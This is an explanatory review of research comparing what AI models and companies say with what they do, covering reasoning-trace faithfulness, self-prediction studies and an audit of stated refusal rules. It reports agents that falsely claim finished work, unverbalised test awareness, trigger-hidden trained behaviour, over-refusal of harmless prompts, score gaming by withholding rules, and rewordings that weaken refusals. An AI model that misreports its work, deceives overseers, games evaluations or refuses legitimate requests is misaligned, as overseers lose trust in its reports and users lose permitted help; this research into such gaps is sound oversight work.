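# The gap between what AI systems and AI companies say and what they do

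## Three places where words and conduct can differ in AI oversight

AI oversight means checking that AI systems and the companies that build them behave acceptably. Developers, customers, regulators and outside evaluators all do some of it, and much of their evidence is text: a model's answer when asked how it would behave, the reasoning it writes out before an answer, and the safety policy on its developer's website. These texts do not always match what the model or the company does.

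*Stated behavior* is what a model or company says it does, did or would do. *Enacted behavior* is what it did, according to a record that it did not create to describe itself, such as a server log or a measured refusal rate.

### Activations, reasoning traces and safety frameworks

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. To produce a reply, software splits the text so far into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns the tokens into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and transforms them through a series of layers into a score for every possible next token. The software then picks either the highest-scoring token or one at random, weighted by the scores, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

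Answers to questions about the model itself (*self-reports*) come from this same procedure. A question about the past is also new input, which changes the activations before the answer begins. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates this with a guessing game. A user tells a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", then asks some turns later which number it was. If the random draw is off until that last reply, every run of the game has identical activations up to the final answer, yet one run may end in 7 and another in 3. The difference therefore did not come from a number the model had already chosen when it wrote "DONE".

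Many current models also write a passage of working, called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought, before they answer. The trace consists of ordinary tokens that the model reads back as it continues, so it can help produce the answer. It is distinct from the model's activations, and its *faithfulness* is how well it reflects what produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for calling a step faithful: the activations must encode the step's content, and that encoding must help cause the output. The paper also distinguishes the raw trace from the summary that some providers show instead, which can lose hesitations and corrections that a reader would want to see.

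Overseers read a model's reasoning trace because it helps them monitor the model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used 13 evaluations to compare monitors that could read the trace with monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. The monitors with access to the trace caught substantially more in almost every setting.

In a *safety framework*, a developer publishes rules on which tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. A typical rule might require stronger security once a model can give real help to someone building a biological weapon. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit to test their models for severe risks and put mitigations in place. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published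 detailed policies by then.

### The three levels

Suppose a hospital is choosing an AI assistant to handle correspondence. Its purchasing team asks the model whether it would ever send a patient's file outside the hospital, and it says it never would. During a trial, the mail log shows that it sent a file to a contractor who had asked politely. This gap between the model's self-report and its actions matters because the hospital may use the self-report to decide what the assistant can access. Testing can't fully replace asking. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) point out in *Strangers to Themselves* that behavioral evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a model may meet, and that long tasks with tools are expensive to construct and hard to measure.

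A model's reasoning trace can differ from the computation behind its output. Suppose a bank uses a model to rank loan applications and write out its reasoning, which cites income and existing debt. A compliance officer reads the trace to decide whether a ranking can stand. Someone then changes only the applicant's postcode, and the ranking flips, though no trace ever mentions postcodes. Similar omissions do seem to occur in practice. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating the activations of Claude, the company's model, into readable text. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the translations contained signs 16% of the time that Claude thought it was being tested, though it never wrote this down. The method sometimes invents details, so the 16% figure may be inaccurate.

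The last place where words and conduct can differ is between a company's policies and its internal practice. For example, a safety framework might promise two weeks of outside testing before every release, while access records show that the testers got their accounts three days before launch. Legislators rely on such promises to decide whether companies can police themselves, and business customers rely on them to decide whether to build on a model.

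### Stated and revealed preferences

People suspected that words were a poor guide to conduct long before AI. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring consumers' preferences from what they buy. Economists call these *revealed* preferences, and they call those people report in surveys *stated* preferences. The two often differ. For example, a shopper may tell an interviewer that animal welfare matters most and then buy the cheapest eggs.

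Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied the distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They wrote 23 general questions and paired each with concrete cases. One question was whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes about occupations, and in its cases the model had to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and for an engineer. Another was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and its cases put the model in charge of a swerving car.

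Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that the car is hypothetical, so the study compares one kind of statement with another. In their own experiments, 20 models had to choose between tasks and then start on the one they picked. The objection seems right for the car but weaker for the pronouns, since choosing the next word is a language model's ordinary behavior.

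The reasoning trace has no obvious counterpart in economics and belongs to research on the internal workings of neural networks. Companies also differ from individual shoppers, and scholars of organizations have their own theory of firms whose practices differ from their policies. Comparing the three levels therefore means combining literatures that developed separately and have different standards of proof.

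### One mismatch and five possible causes

Suppose a software firm asks its coding agent whether it always runs the project's tests before reporting a job as finished. The agent answers yes. Over the next month it reports 200 jobs as finished, and for 30 of them the firm's log contains no test run.

The most alarming explanation is deliberate deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Thirty missing test runs fall well short of showing that. Shkolnikov imagines a machine that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and does not admit it. This looks exactly like a cover-up, but the machine does not choose the false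 report for its effect on anyone.

Falsehoods that change when the audience changes would be better evidence of deception. Smith and colleagues compare a dog that whines at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly does not believe it, habit is the likelier explanation. The firm could run a similar test by telling the agent that a reviewer has the test log open. If the false claims continue at the same rate, they probably have little to do with what the reviewer will believe. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025), a study of agents that misreport failed tasks to their users, offers a similar explanation: training rewards answers that look complete, error messages are easy to overlook, and an agent can report success without any objective to deceive. That case does not fit neatly among the five causes, because it produces the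 same false report as deception but needs a different fix.

The agent may also lack access to its own workings. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) followed a Claude model's activations as it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, but it had learned a different way to add. A coding agent's "yes, always" could likewise describe how good programmers work rather than what the agent itself does.

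Some self-reports do draw on a model's internal state. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and found "soccer" in a small set of internal patterns before it answered. When they swapped that pattern for "rugby", Claude reported rugby. But this set makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and the rest is harder for it to report.

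The answer may also have been true when the agent gave it, and the behavior changed afterwards, perhaps because the developer updated the model in the second week. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behavior so that they would predict it better. The training also changed the behavior, and the models ended up partly describing how they used to behave. With company documents, the text can change too. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists periodic updating as a standard part of the frameworks.

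An AI's statement that it always runs the tests may be too vague to be false. "The tests" might mean the full suite or the two files that matter, and "always" might or might not cover a corrected typo in the documentation. A yes-or-no question hides this ambiguity. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, but also let them answer "depends" or "equal preference". Those two answers made up between 48% and 100% of responses, depending on the model. Forcing a choice would have made weak or absent preferences look like firm principles.

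Finally, the mismatch may come from the measurement. The firm's log might capture only tests that start from one command. Mahajan and colleagues show how large measurement effects can be. They ranked 16 values by each model's stated preferences in abstract questions, ranked them again by its choices in dilemmas, and computed how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. When neutral answers weren't allowed in either the questions or the dilemmas, one large Llama model scored about 0.2. Allowing them in the abstract questions raised its score to about 0.7. When they were allowed in the dilemmas too, many models' scores fell to around zero or below. A report that a model ignores its own values could therefore depend on the answer format.

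Random variation in behavior can also lower a predictor's score. Blandfort and Pawar account for this with a *noise ceiling*, an estimate of the score that a perfect predictor would get given the noise in the measured behavior. Without this estimate, a low score might only mean that the behavior was too unstable to predict.

The person or program that judges whether words and conduct match can also be wrong. Li and colleagues gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's security analysis of it, and the correct answer. Across three analyzed models, human reviewers had marked 34 analyses as incorrect, but the jury marked only 4 of those as incorrect.

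All five causes could be at work in the same 30 jobs, and the log alone cannot separate them.

### Methods of detection and four questions for each case

There are three kinds of methods for finding gaps. A *consistency check* compares two statements, or a statement and an action, that should agree, as the hospital's trial did. *Probing* uses a simple classifier, trained on labeled examples, to detect a property from the model's activations. A *document-versus-log audit* compares a written rule or description with records of what happened. The access records made this possible in the case of the outside testers.

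Each of these can establish more in some cases than in others. Four questions help compare cases as different as a model's arithmetic and a company's release schedule.

Whether vagueness can be ruled out as the explanation for a gap between words and conduct depends largely on which statement is compared with the conduct. A one-word answer to a forced choice commits the speaker to less than a published, dated rule does, and a reasoning trace may not be meant to describe anything.

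Researchers who test a model usually keep their own records of its conduct. When a company's conduct is under examination, the company normally owns the logs and decides who sees them, but there are exceptions. For example, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR published an account of this work in March 2026.

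Researchers can often rerun the situation a model faced, which is a large advantage. They can restart the model from any point in a transcript, change a single detail such as the postcode, and repeat the run a thousand times. They cannot do this with a company's decision, for example to see whether it would still have launched a product in March under a more cautious chief executive.

Researchers sometimes plant the true answer in a model so that they can check what it says. For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, they inserted the activation pattern for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The paper reports that the best models it covers, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the most favorable settings. The production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an insertion.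 Outside such experiments, the truth is usually disputed, especially when the question is about intent. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty. Without such examples, researchers can't measure how accurate a deception detector is.

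## Asking models to predict their own behavior

Behavior is easier to study than deception because researchers can count what a model does without deciding what it intended. Blandfort and Pawar measured how models behaved in nine evaluations and asked the models to predict the results. Three evaluations used exam questions to measure how often a model answered correctly, gave in to a user who disagreed, and picked a wrong answer that earned more points. Two put the model in charge of airline customer service and counted how often it broke company policy and passed the customer to a human. The other four covered demographic bias, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools under pressure, and acts such as blackmail in fictional workplaces.

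The study's twelve entries were six small or mid-sized models, plus two entries each for Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, one with reasoning off and one with a little reasoning. The fifteen prediction methods differed in what information they used and whose behavior the questions were about. Some didn't involve querying the model.

### From a measured rate to a correlation

One evaluation tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. The researchers took 20 questions from each of 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. After the model answered, a simulated user insisted that a different option was right. Each subject is a *condition*, and its *measured rate* is the share of initially correct answers that the model then changed.

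The model also predicted its rate for each subject. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. A score of +1 means the predictions rise exactly in line with the measurements, 0 means there is no linear relationship, and a negative score means the model tends to predict high rates where its real rates are low. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores 0. Suppose a model abandons 40% of its correct answers in law, 50% in history and 60% in physics. Predictions of 5%, 10% and 15% would score +1, although all three are far too low. The researchers therefore measured overestimates and underestimates separately.

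Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject. When it saw the exact questions, its predictions correlated with its behavior at +0.20. The average of the other models' measured rates, which requires no predictions from Llama, correlated more strongly with Llama's behavior, at +0.37.

The measured rates are noisy. If a model's true rate is 30%, the rate in a sample of 20 answers will typically be off by about ten percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the resulting noise ceiling by simulating repeated measurements and taking the square root of the agreement between them. They excluded a model's results on an evaluation if the ceiling was below about 0.71 or if the behavior never varied. This removed some of the cases that matter most for safety. For example, GPT-5.5 never used a forbidden tool in the test conditions, so there were no differences between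 conditions to predict.

### The same question about AI agents in general

Across the remaining cases, direct self-reports correlated with behavior at only +0.04. Showing the model its own measured rates in other conditions raised this to +0.19, and showing it the exact test items raised it to +0.24. Even +0.24 is less than a third of the correlation the noise ceilings allow.

The +0.24 could reflect modest self-knowledge, or just knowledge of how AI agents generally behave. Someone can correctly predict that they will be more nervous before surgery than before a haircut, but a stranger could make the same prediction about them. Blandfort and Pawar therefore also asked the models what "capable AI agents in general" would do on the same items. These answers predicted each model's behavior at +0.28, about as well as its answers about itself.

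Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted a model's behavior better still, at +0.35. Some of that lead may come from averaging several models' answers, which cancels out individual errors. Without averaging, each model's answers correlated with its own behavior at +0.27 and with other models' behavior at +0.25. A positive correlation could therefore mean just that a model has a reasonable theory of how AI assistants behave.

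The generic question still used "you" to describe the situation, so the model might have imagined itself in it. The researchers therefore rewrote the descriptions in the third person and repeated the test on five evaluations. Questions about the model scored +0.37 and questions about a generic agent scored +0.38.

A second objection is that there may be little about any one model to know. If all models find the same exam subjects hard, even perfect self-knowledge would look generic. To check this, the researchers estimated how much of the reliable variation in a model's behavior the other models' average leaves unexplained:

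share specific to the model = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the other models' average, and c is the noise ceiling. The share was about 0.04 for exam accuracy, so the exam evaluation could hardly have revealed self-knowledge. For breaking airline policy it was about 0.97, so self-knowledge could have shown up, but self-report scored +0.01, and +0.11 with the test items. The airline result is weaker evidence than it looks because each model had only seven test conditions and saw only the opening of a long interaction.

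The results leave room for a little self-knowledge. After accounting for other models' behavior, predictions made with the test items still correlated at +0.12 with the model's own behavior, mostly from demographic bias and sycophancy. That could also be because the model read the items well, in a way the other models' average doesn't capture.

### A bias in the model's favor

Models consistently gave more favorable predictions when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behavior, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. When they could see the test items, the difference was 9 points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main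 findings.

The wording seems to change what kind of answer the model gives. Asking "Would you?" tends to produce a statement of policy, often exactly 0%, while the generic question produces an estimate of frequency. More explicit questions made the denials stronger. One Gemini model predicted that it would choose wrong answers for points 75% of the time on average, but its prediction fell to zero when the question identified this as the behavior under test.

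The models might be able to predict their real rates but report different ones. The researchers tested this with a method used in surveys on embarrassing subjects, in which respondents say only how many items on a list apply to them, not which ones. If the models were concealing accurate self-knowledge, this method should have revealed some of it. On four evaluations with the six smaller models, the resulting predictions had an average correlation of zero with behavior. This suggests a lack of self-knowledge more than concealment, though the researchers say their tests cannot fully separate the two.

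### Larger models and extra training

Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models'. The estimated improvement was +0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest benefit. Among the twelve entries, those with higher exam accuracy tended to give better self-reports (correlation +0.48), but a correlation that strong could easily arise by chance with so few entries.

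Training looks more promising at first. Researchers can *finetune* a model, or train it further on a narrow set of examples. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models predicted their own behavior better than other models could, even after the other models had trained on records of that behavior. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, made several model families better at answering questions about their own behavior.

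Blandfort and Pawar reproduced the basic gain in a version of Binder's experiment. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict features of its next response, such as its second word, and its accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. But its self-reports about broader behavior barely improved, from +0.18 to +0.19. They hypothesize that the model can learn to report a feature of one response because that feature is present in the activations that produce the response, while a rate across hundreds of situations isn't present in any single computation. This hypothesis fits their results well.

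Training models on their own measured rates changed their behavior and made it more typical of AI models. On the demographic bias evaluation, the correlation between Llama's self-reports and its actual behavior rose by 0.22, but the correlation between other models' average behavior and Llama's also rose by 0.13. More than half of the apparent gain in self-knowledge could therefore have come from Llama becoming easier for anyone to predict.

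### Stated intentions in one conversation and in two

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) got more favorable results by asking narrower questions. Many earlier studies gave models the Big Five, a questionnaire about broad personality traits such as agreeableness. Even in people, such traits rarely correlate with a specific behavior above about 0.20. The narrower questions draw on the theory of planned behavior, from social psychology, which concerns attitudes and intentions toward a particular act. People's intentions correlate with their behavior at about 0.47. For a card game, a Big Five question might ask whether the model is cautious in general, while the narrower question asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

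The researchers tested 11 models on risk-taking in the card game, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They ran each model under 54 combinations of settings and prompts and checked whether its self-reports and behavior varied together. With the questions and the task in one conversation, the average correlation for the first three tasks was +0.40, close to the human figure. The correlations for Big Five scores were near zero. On implicit bias the correlation was −0.59, meaning that models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias tended to give more stereotyped answers. The researchers expected this from research on people, but it would mislead anyone who took the self-reports at face value.

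They then put the questions and the task in separate conversations. The correlation for sycophancy fell from +0.47 to −0.07, while the correlation for honesty fell only from +0.67 to +0.53. The models' self-reports about sycophancy stayed fairly stable between the two setups, but their behavior did not. Answering questions about a behavior seems to have led the models to adopt it. Across all four tasks, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation.

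The second arrangement is the relevant one for a hospital that questions a model before buying it, because the hospital will later use the model in other conversations. The honesty result is the best evidence here that a self-report can carry over from one conversation to another. But the two conversations shared a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message), which may have pushed the answers and the behavior in the same direction.

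### Questionnaires compared with ratings and advice

Broad questionnaires may also fail because they use concepts designed for people. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 new items about chatbots' habits, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers grouped into five stable traits, and 151 people rated samples of the models' writing for the same traits.

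The questionnaire gave consistent results, but the average correlation between the self-reports and the human ratings was only 0.09. Noise in the human ratings can't explain this, since the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that estimate is compatible with zero. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as far more guarded.

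Contreras also had three AI models rate the writing. For responsiveness, which is roughly how well a model adapts and engages, self-reports correlated with the AI ratings at 0.53 and with the human ratings at 0.18. This is one result among many and could be due to chance. If it holds up, a developer who checks self-reports only against AI ratings could judge them accurate when human readers would not.

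Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues matched the statements to the behavior more closely in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026). They reworded 155 questionnaire items as claims about the advice a model gives, then built about 2,300 dilemmas from them. In one, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten human annotators preferred waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

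To compare self-reports with advice, the researchers used only dilemmas that divided the annotators, so that models could not just follow a social norm. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. This contrast is somewhat unreliable, because the midpoint of a rating scale need not correspond to recommending the impulsive option in half of these dilemmas. Ranking the models on both measures avoids this problem, but the rankings also matched poorly, and models that claimed more of a trait often didn't show more of it.

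### Behavior that training put there

The strongest evidence for accurate self-reports comes from models whose behavior researchers have deliberately changed. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* summarizes work in which Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of insecure code. The model could then state that it wrote insecure code, although nobody had trained it to describe itself.

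Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that lets a model describe its trained behavior. They trained one model to prefer risky gambles and another to write insecure code, adjusting only a tiny component in a single layer. Then they asked questions such as whether the model preferred risk or safety. All of the first model's answers described the trained behavior, as did 85% of the second's. Adding one fixed pattern to the original model's activations had nearly the same effect as the training. A model might therefore describe itself correctly without observing its own behavior, because the same pattern pushes both its choices and its descriptions toward risk.

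*Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026) compares how harmful GPT-4.1 models rate themselves with how harmful they are when tested. Training the models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code made them harmful in unrelated conversations, and then training them on correct examples partly reversed this. Across 15 versions of the models, self-rated and measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

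However, corrective training lowered the models' ratings of their own harmfulness more than it lowered their actual harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models trained on wrong trivia averaged 0.71 for harmfulness and rated themselves at 0.62. After the corrective training, they averaged 0.43 but rated themselves at 0.14. Part of this gap may arise because the harmfulness score used the worst of ten responses to each prompt, while a self-rating may describe typical behavior. Still, a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the corrective training worked.

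Models fail to report other trained-in behavior. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) trained a model to leave certain ingredients out of dishes. Compliance rose from 4% to 90%, while the model's score for stating the restrictions when asked fell from 0.48 to 0.16 out of 5. It did better on individual ingredients, where its reports were more accurate than a probe. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) describes earlier work which found that self-reports get worse when the trained behavior appears only in response to a trigger. Ordinary testing is also likely to miss such behavior.

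### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies comparing different things. Blandfort and Pawar ask whether a model can tell in which situations it will behave worse. Contreras asks whether self-reports can be used to rank different models, and Vaugrante and colleagues ask whether they reflect a change in one model after training. A model could correctly report that training had made it harmful and still be unable to predict whether it gives in to users more often about law or physics.

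Vaugrante and colleagues compared almost harmless models with very harmful ones, and differences this large are easier to rank. Commercial assistants have had similar training and probably differ less. The finetuning results therefore support using self-reports to warn of large, general changes, but provide little evidence on whether self-reports can distinguish between two ordinary products.

More specific questions generally help models predict their own behavior. Specificity may also matter when asking a model which requests it refuses or whether it has just lied. But it isn't enough on its own. Kocielnik and colleagues asked specific questions, yet the correlation between predicted and actual sycophancy disappeared when they put the prediction and the behavior in separate conversations. Blandfort and Pawar gave models the exact test items, and a generic question worked just as well.

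Kocielnik and colleagues did not include that generic question, so some of the correlation they found could reflect general knowledge about AI. The finetuning experiments are less open to this objection, because general knowledge can't explain why a model's answer changes after training. But the training may have changed how the model describes *every* AI. Blandfort and Pawar saw a hint of this when they had models predict how other, named models would do on exam questions. The predictions fit the predicting model's own results (+0.28) better than the results of the model it was asked about (+0.21). Researchers could check by training a model to take risks and then asking it about AI agents in general. If it calls them all reckless, a developer could still learn from its self-report that something had changed, but the self-report would not show that the model can tell itself apart from other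 AIs.

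## Comparing the safety rules models state with the requests they refuse

A business that deploys a chatbot may care less about how often the chatbot fails than about its rules for which requests to refuse and when to make exceptions. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, Mittal (2026) had four models state such rules and then checked whether they followed them. This method, the Symbolic-Neural Consistency Audit, differs from other audits, which compare a model's conduct with rules that its developer wrote.

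### From five questions to a score

For each of 45 categories of harmful request, such as threats or copyright infringement, Mittal opened a new conversation and asked the model five questions. The first four covered what it does by default, when it refuses, when it complies, and whether the phrasing of a request matters. In the fifth, the model had to complete a one-sentence policy. In the prompt, Mittal told the model to give concrete criteria and warned it that a test would follow.

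DeepSeek-V3.1 then sorted the answers into four types. An *absolute* rule allows no exceptions. A *conditional* rule requires refusal by default but names exceptions, such as an educational purpose. An *adaptive* rule has exceptions and depends on how the user frames the request, for example as fiction. An *opaque* answer is too vague to test. When Mittal asked o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, about hate speech, it replied only, "I'm sorry, but I can't share that."

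The behavioral test then used new conversations that didn't mention the rules. Most of the harmful requests came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 prompts with 20 rewordings of each. Two other sets, XSTest and OR-Bench, contain many harmless requests that sound dangerous. A program labeled each reply as a refusal or compliance, and passed unclear cases to DeepSeek-V3.1.

The score for one category is a simple fraction:

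consistency score = (prompts where the model did what its rule predicts) / (prompts for which its rule makes a prediction)

Suppose a model states that it refuses requests about picking locks unless the user owns the lock. The test has ten requests for help breaking into other people's homes and two harmless questions about how locks work. The rule predicts refusal for the ten requests but doesn't clearly cover the two questions, so they aren't scored. If the model refuses seven of the ten, its score is 7/10, or 0.70. If it had instead stated that it refuses every request about picking locks, the two questions would count too, and answering both would lower its score to 7/12, or about 0.58.

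GPT-4.1 stated that it refuses all requests for threats and intimidation. It refused 72 of 207, so its score for that category is 0.348. A model's overall score is the average of its scores in all categories for which it stated a testable rule.

| Model | Absolute rules (of 45) | No testable rule | Consistency score | Refusals, original wording | Refusals, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20 | 13 | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |
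| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 0 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34 | 0 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 36 | 0 | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |

Broken absolute rules made up 82% of the 14,072 violations, partly because absolute rules were so common. Llama, for example, stated an absolute rule in 80% of categories, and breaking those rules accounted for 87% of its violations. All four models stated the same type of rule in only 5 of the 45 categories.

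When a model breaks its stated rule, its behavior can be too lax or the rule can be too strict. GPT-4.1's behavior on threats looks too lax. DeepSeek said it always refuses religious proselytizing, but it scored 0.021 in this category and wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when Mittal asked for one. Few people would want a chatbot to refuse that request, so DeepSeek's self-report should change rather than its behavior.

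### A score close to a refusal rate

All three kinds of testable rule predict refusal on every SORRY-Bench prompt. Mittal reasons that these prompts are plainly harmful and lack the context that would trigger an exception. But this means the test is the same for a model whose stated rule is "never" and one whose stated rule is "only for teachers", and a model that refused everything would pass regardless of the exceptions it had stated.

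The harmless prompts were supposed to prevent this, at least for absolute rules. Mittal's definition says that a model with an absolute rule breaks it by answering a harmless XSTest prompt in that category. Three of the four models answered most XSTest prompts, yet Mittal counted no violations from that set or from OR-Bench. The harmless prompts probably hardly entered the score, which would then be close to a refusal rate on SORRY-Bench. Mittal instead takes the lack of violations on harmless prompts as a sign that the counted violations are genuine.

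This matters most for o4-mini, which refused every OR-Bench prompt, although all of them are harmless. OpenAI's system card reports that o4-mini answered 81% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects in the company's own test, which used different prompts. Some of the difference may come from a filter in Microsoft's Azure cloud service, through which Mittal ran the models. The filter can block a request before the model writes anything, and Mittal counted those blocks as refusals by the model.

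GPT-4.1's lead over DeepSeek also looks doubtful, because it seems to come less from describing itself accurately than from stating adaptive rules, which got an easier test. The two models refused almost the same share of prompts in their original wording, 67% and 66%, but GPT-4.1 scored nearly twice as high. Judging by the violation counts, Mittal tested each of GPT-4.1's 32 adaptive rules on about 10 prompts, apparently in their original wording, and each of its other rules on about 200, nearly all reworded. The adaptive rules scored 0.636 and the others about 0.32. If the adaptive rules had scored the same as the others, GPT-4.1's overall score would have been barely above DeepSeek's 0.294.

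### How refusing to state a rule can raise the score

Opaque answers don't count toward the average, so a model can raise its score by not describing its rules in categories where it does poorly. A model that scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2 in four categories averages 0.55. If it declines to describe its rules for the last two, its average rises to 0.85 with no change in its conduct. A developer who trained a model to maximize this score could end up teaching it to withhold its rules in the categories where it scores worst.

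Mittal addresses this with a second version of the score, which multiplies the first by the share of categories with a testable rule. The imaginary model's score drops to about 0.43, and o4-mini's drops from 0.800 to 0.568, just ahead of GPT-4.1's. This correction is harsh because it treats every unstated rule as a rule the model always breaks. There may also be a good reason to leave a model's exceptions unstated, since users could exploit them.

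The 13 opaque answers probably didn't help o4-mini much. Going by its refusal rates, it would have scored roughly 0.76 if it had claimed to refuse everything in all 45 categories. The ranking also stayed the same when Mittal compared the models on only the 32 categories where all of them had stated a rule.

The penalized score is less stable because it depends on who decides a rule is too vague. When Mittal had GPT-4o sort the rules again, it moved 13 of o4-mini's absolute rules to opaque. That could leave as many as 26 of 45 categories without a testable rule. If o4-mini's average on the remaining categories stayed at 0.800, its penalized score would be about 0.34, well below GPT-4.1's.

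### Labels, judges and category names

The program that labeled the replies looked for 48 phrases such as "I cannot". If a long reply contained one, DeepSeek-V3.1 read the reply and decided how to label it. If a reply had substantial content and none of the phrases, the program counted it as compliance without further review. Any polite refusal it missed would therefore count as a broken rule.

Such misses can be common. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) compared a different list of phrases with human labels on 200 replies, and the list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly indirect ones. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the test prompts, measured agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phrase matching scored 0.37 and GPT-4o scored 0.79. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) used two AI judges from different model families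 instead of phrases. Mittal's two-stage method should do better than phrases alone, and in a pilot on five categories its first stage agreed with an AI judge more than 85% of the time. Even at that rate, there could be many errors across tens of thousands of replies.

The rewordings make this worse. It's fair to include them, since a model that says it refuses "regardless of framing" should do so. But with 20 rewordings for each original, they almost entirely determine the score for absolute and conditional rules, so the score measures robustness to rewording more than self-knowledge. Some rewordings are translations, and a list of English phrases could miss a refusal in another language. Others confuse weaker models into replying with nonsense. Xie and colleagues count nonsense as a refusal, because it gives the user no help, while Mittal's program would usually count it as compliance. So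 part of the drop in refusals on reworded prompts, 52 percentage points for DeepSeek, may not be real.

Mittal describes DeepSeek-V3.1 as external to the models under test, although it is one of the four. Using it to sort the rules seems to have done little harm, since GPT-4o sorted 43 of DeepSeek's own 45 rules the same way. But GPT-4o didn't recheck the labels on replies, and DeepSeek also labeled the unclear cases among its own replies.

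Differences in category names may be a bigger problem. Mittal asked the models about "unauthorized legal advice" and "risky financial advice", while SORRY-Bench calls these categories legal consulting advice and financial advice. One of the legal prompts is a request for a lease for a house in New Jersey. GPT-4.1's stated rule was to refuse unauthorized legal advice unless the question was hypothetical or academic, and it drafted the lease. Mittal counts this as a violation, but the rule could reasonably have meant something else. Mittal calls all the SORRY-Bench prompts clearly harmful, while Xie and colleagues say that developers disagree about several of the categories.

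Showing the model the exact request removes this ambiguity. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, showed four models the exact requests, and they predicted their own refusals with 80% to 96% accuracy. Accuracy was only 56% to 79% on requests that a model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Here too, the results depended on which responses were labeled refusals. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 89% to 57%.

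The models in Mittal's audit are also old. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT in February 2026, two months before the audit came out, and its developer documentation lists January 14, 2027 as the date for removing GPT-4.1 from its API. On a general capability index, Llama-3.3-70B scores 14, while the best models tested by Wang and colleagues score 57. The audit's scores are therefore weak evidence about current products. Mittal's broader conclusion, that reasoning models are more consistent but less able to state their rules, is based on o4-mini alone. The procedure would be easy to repeat on newer models, ideally with the same number of prompts for every type of rule.

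### What happens to neutral answers

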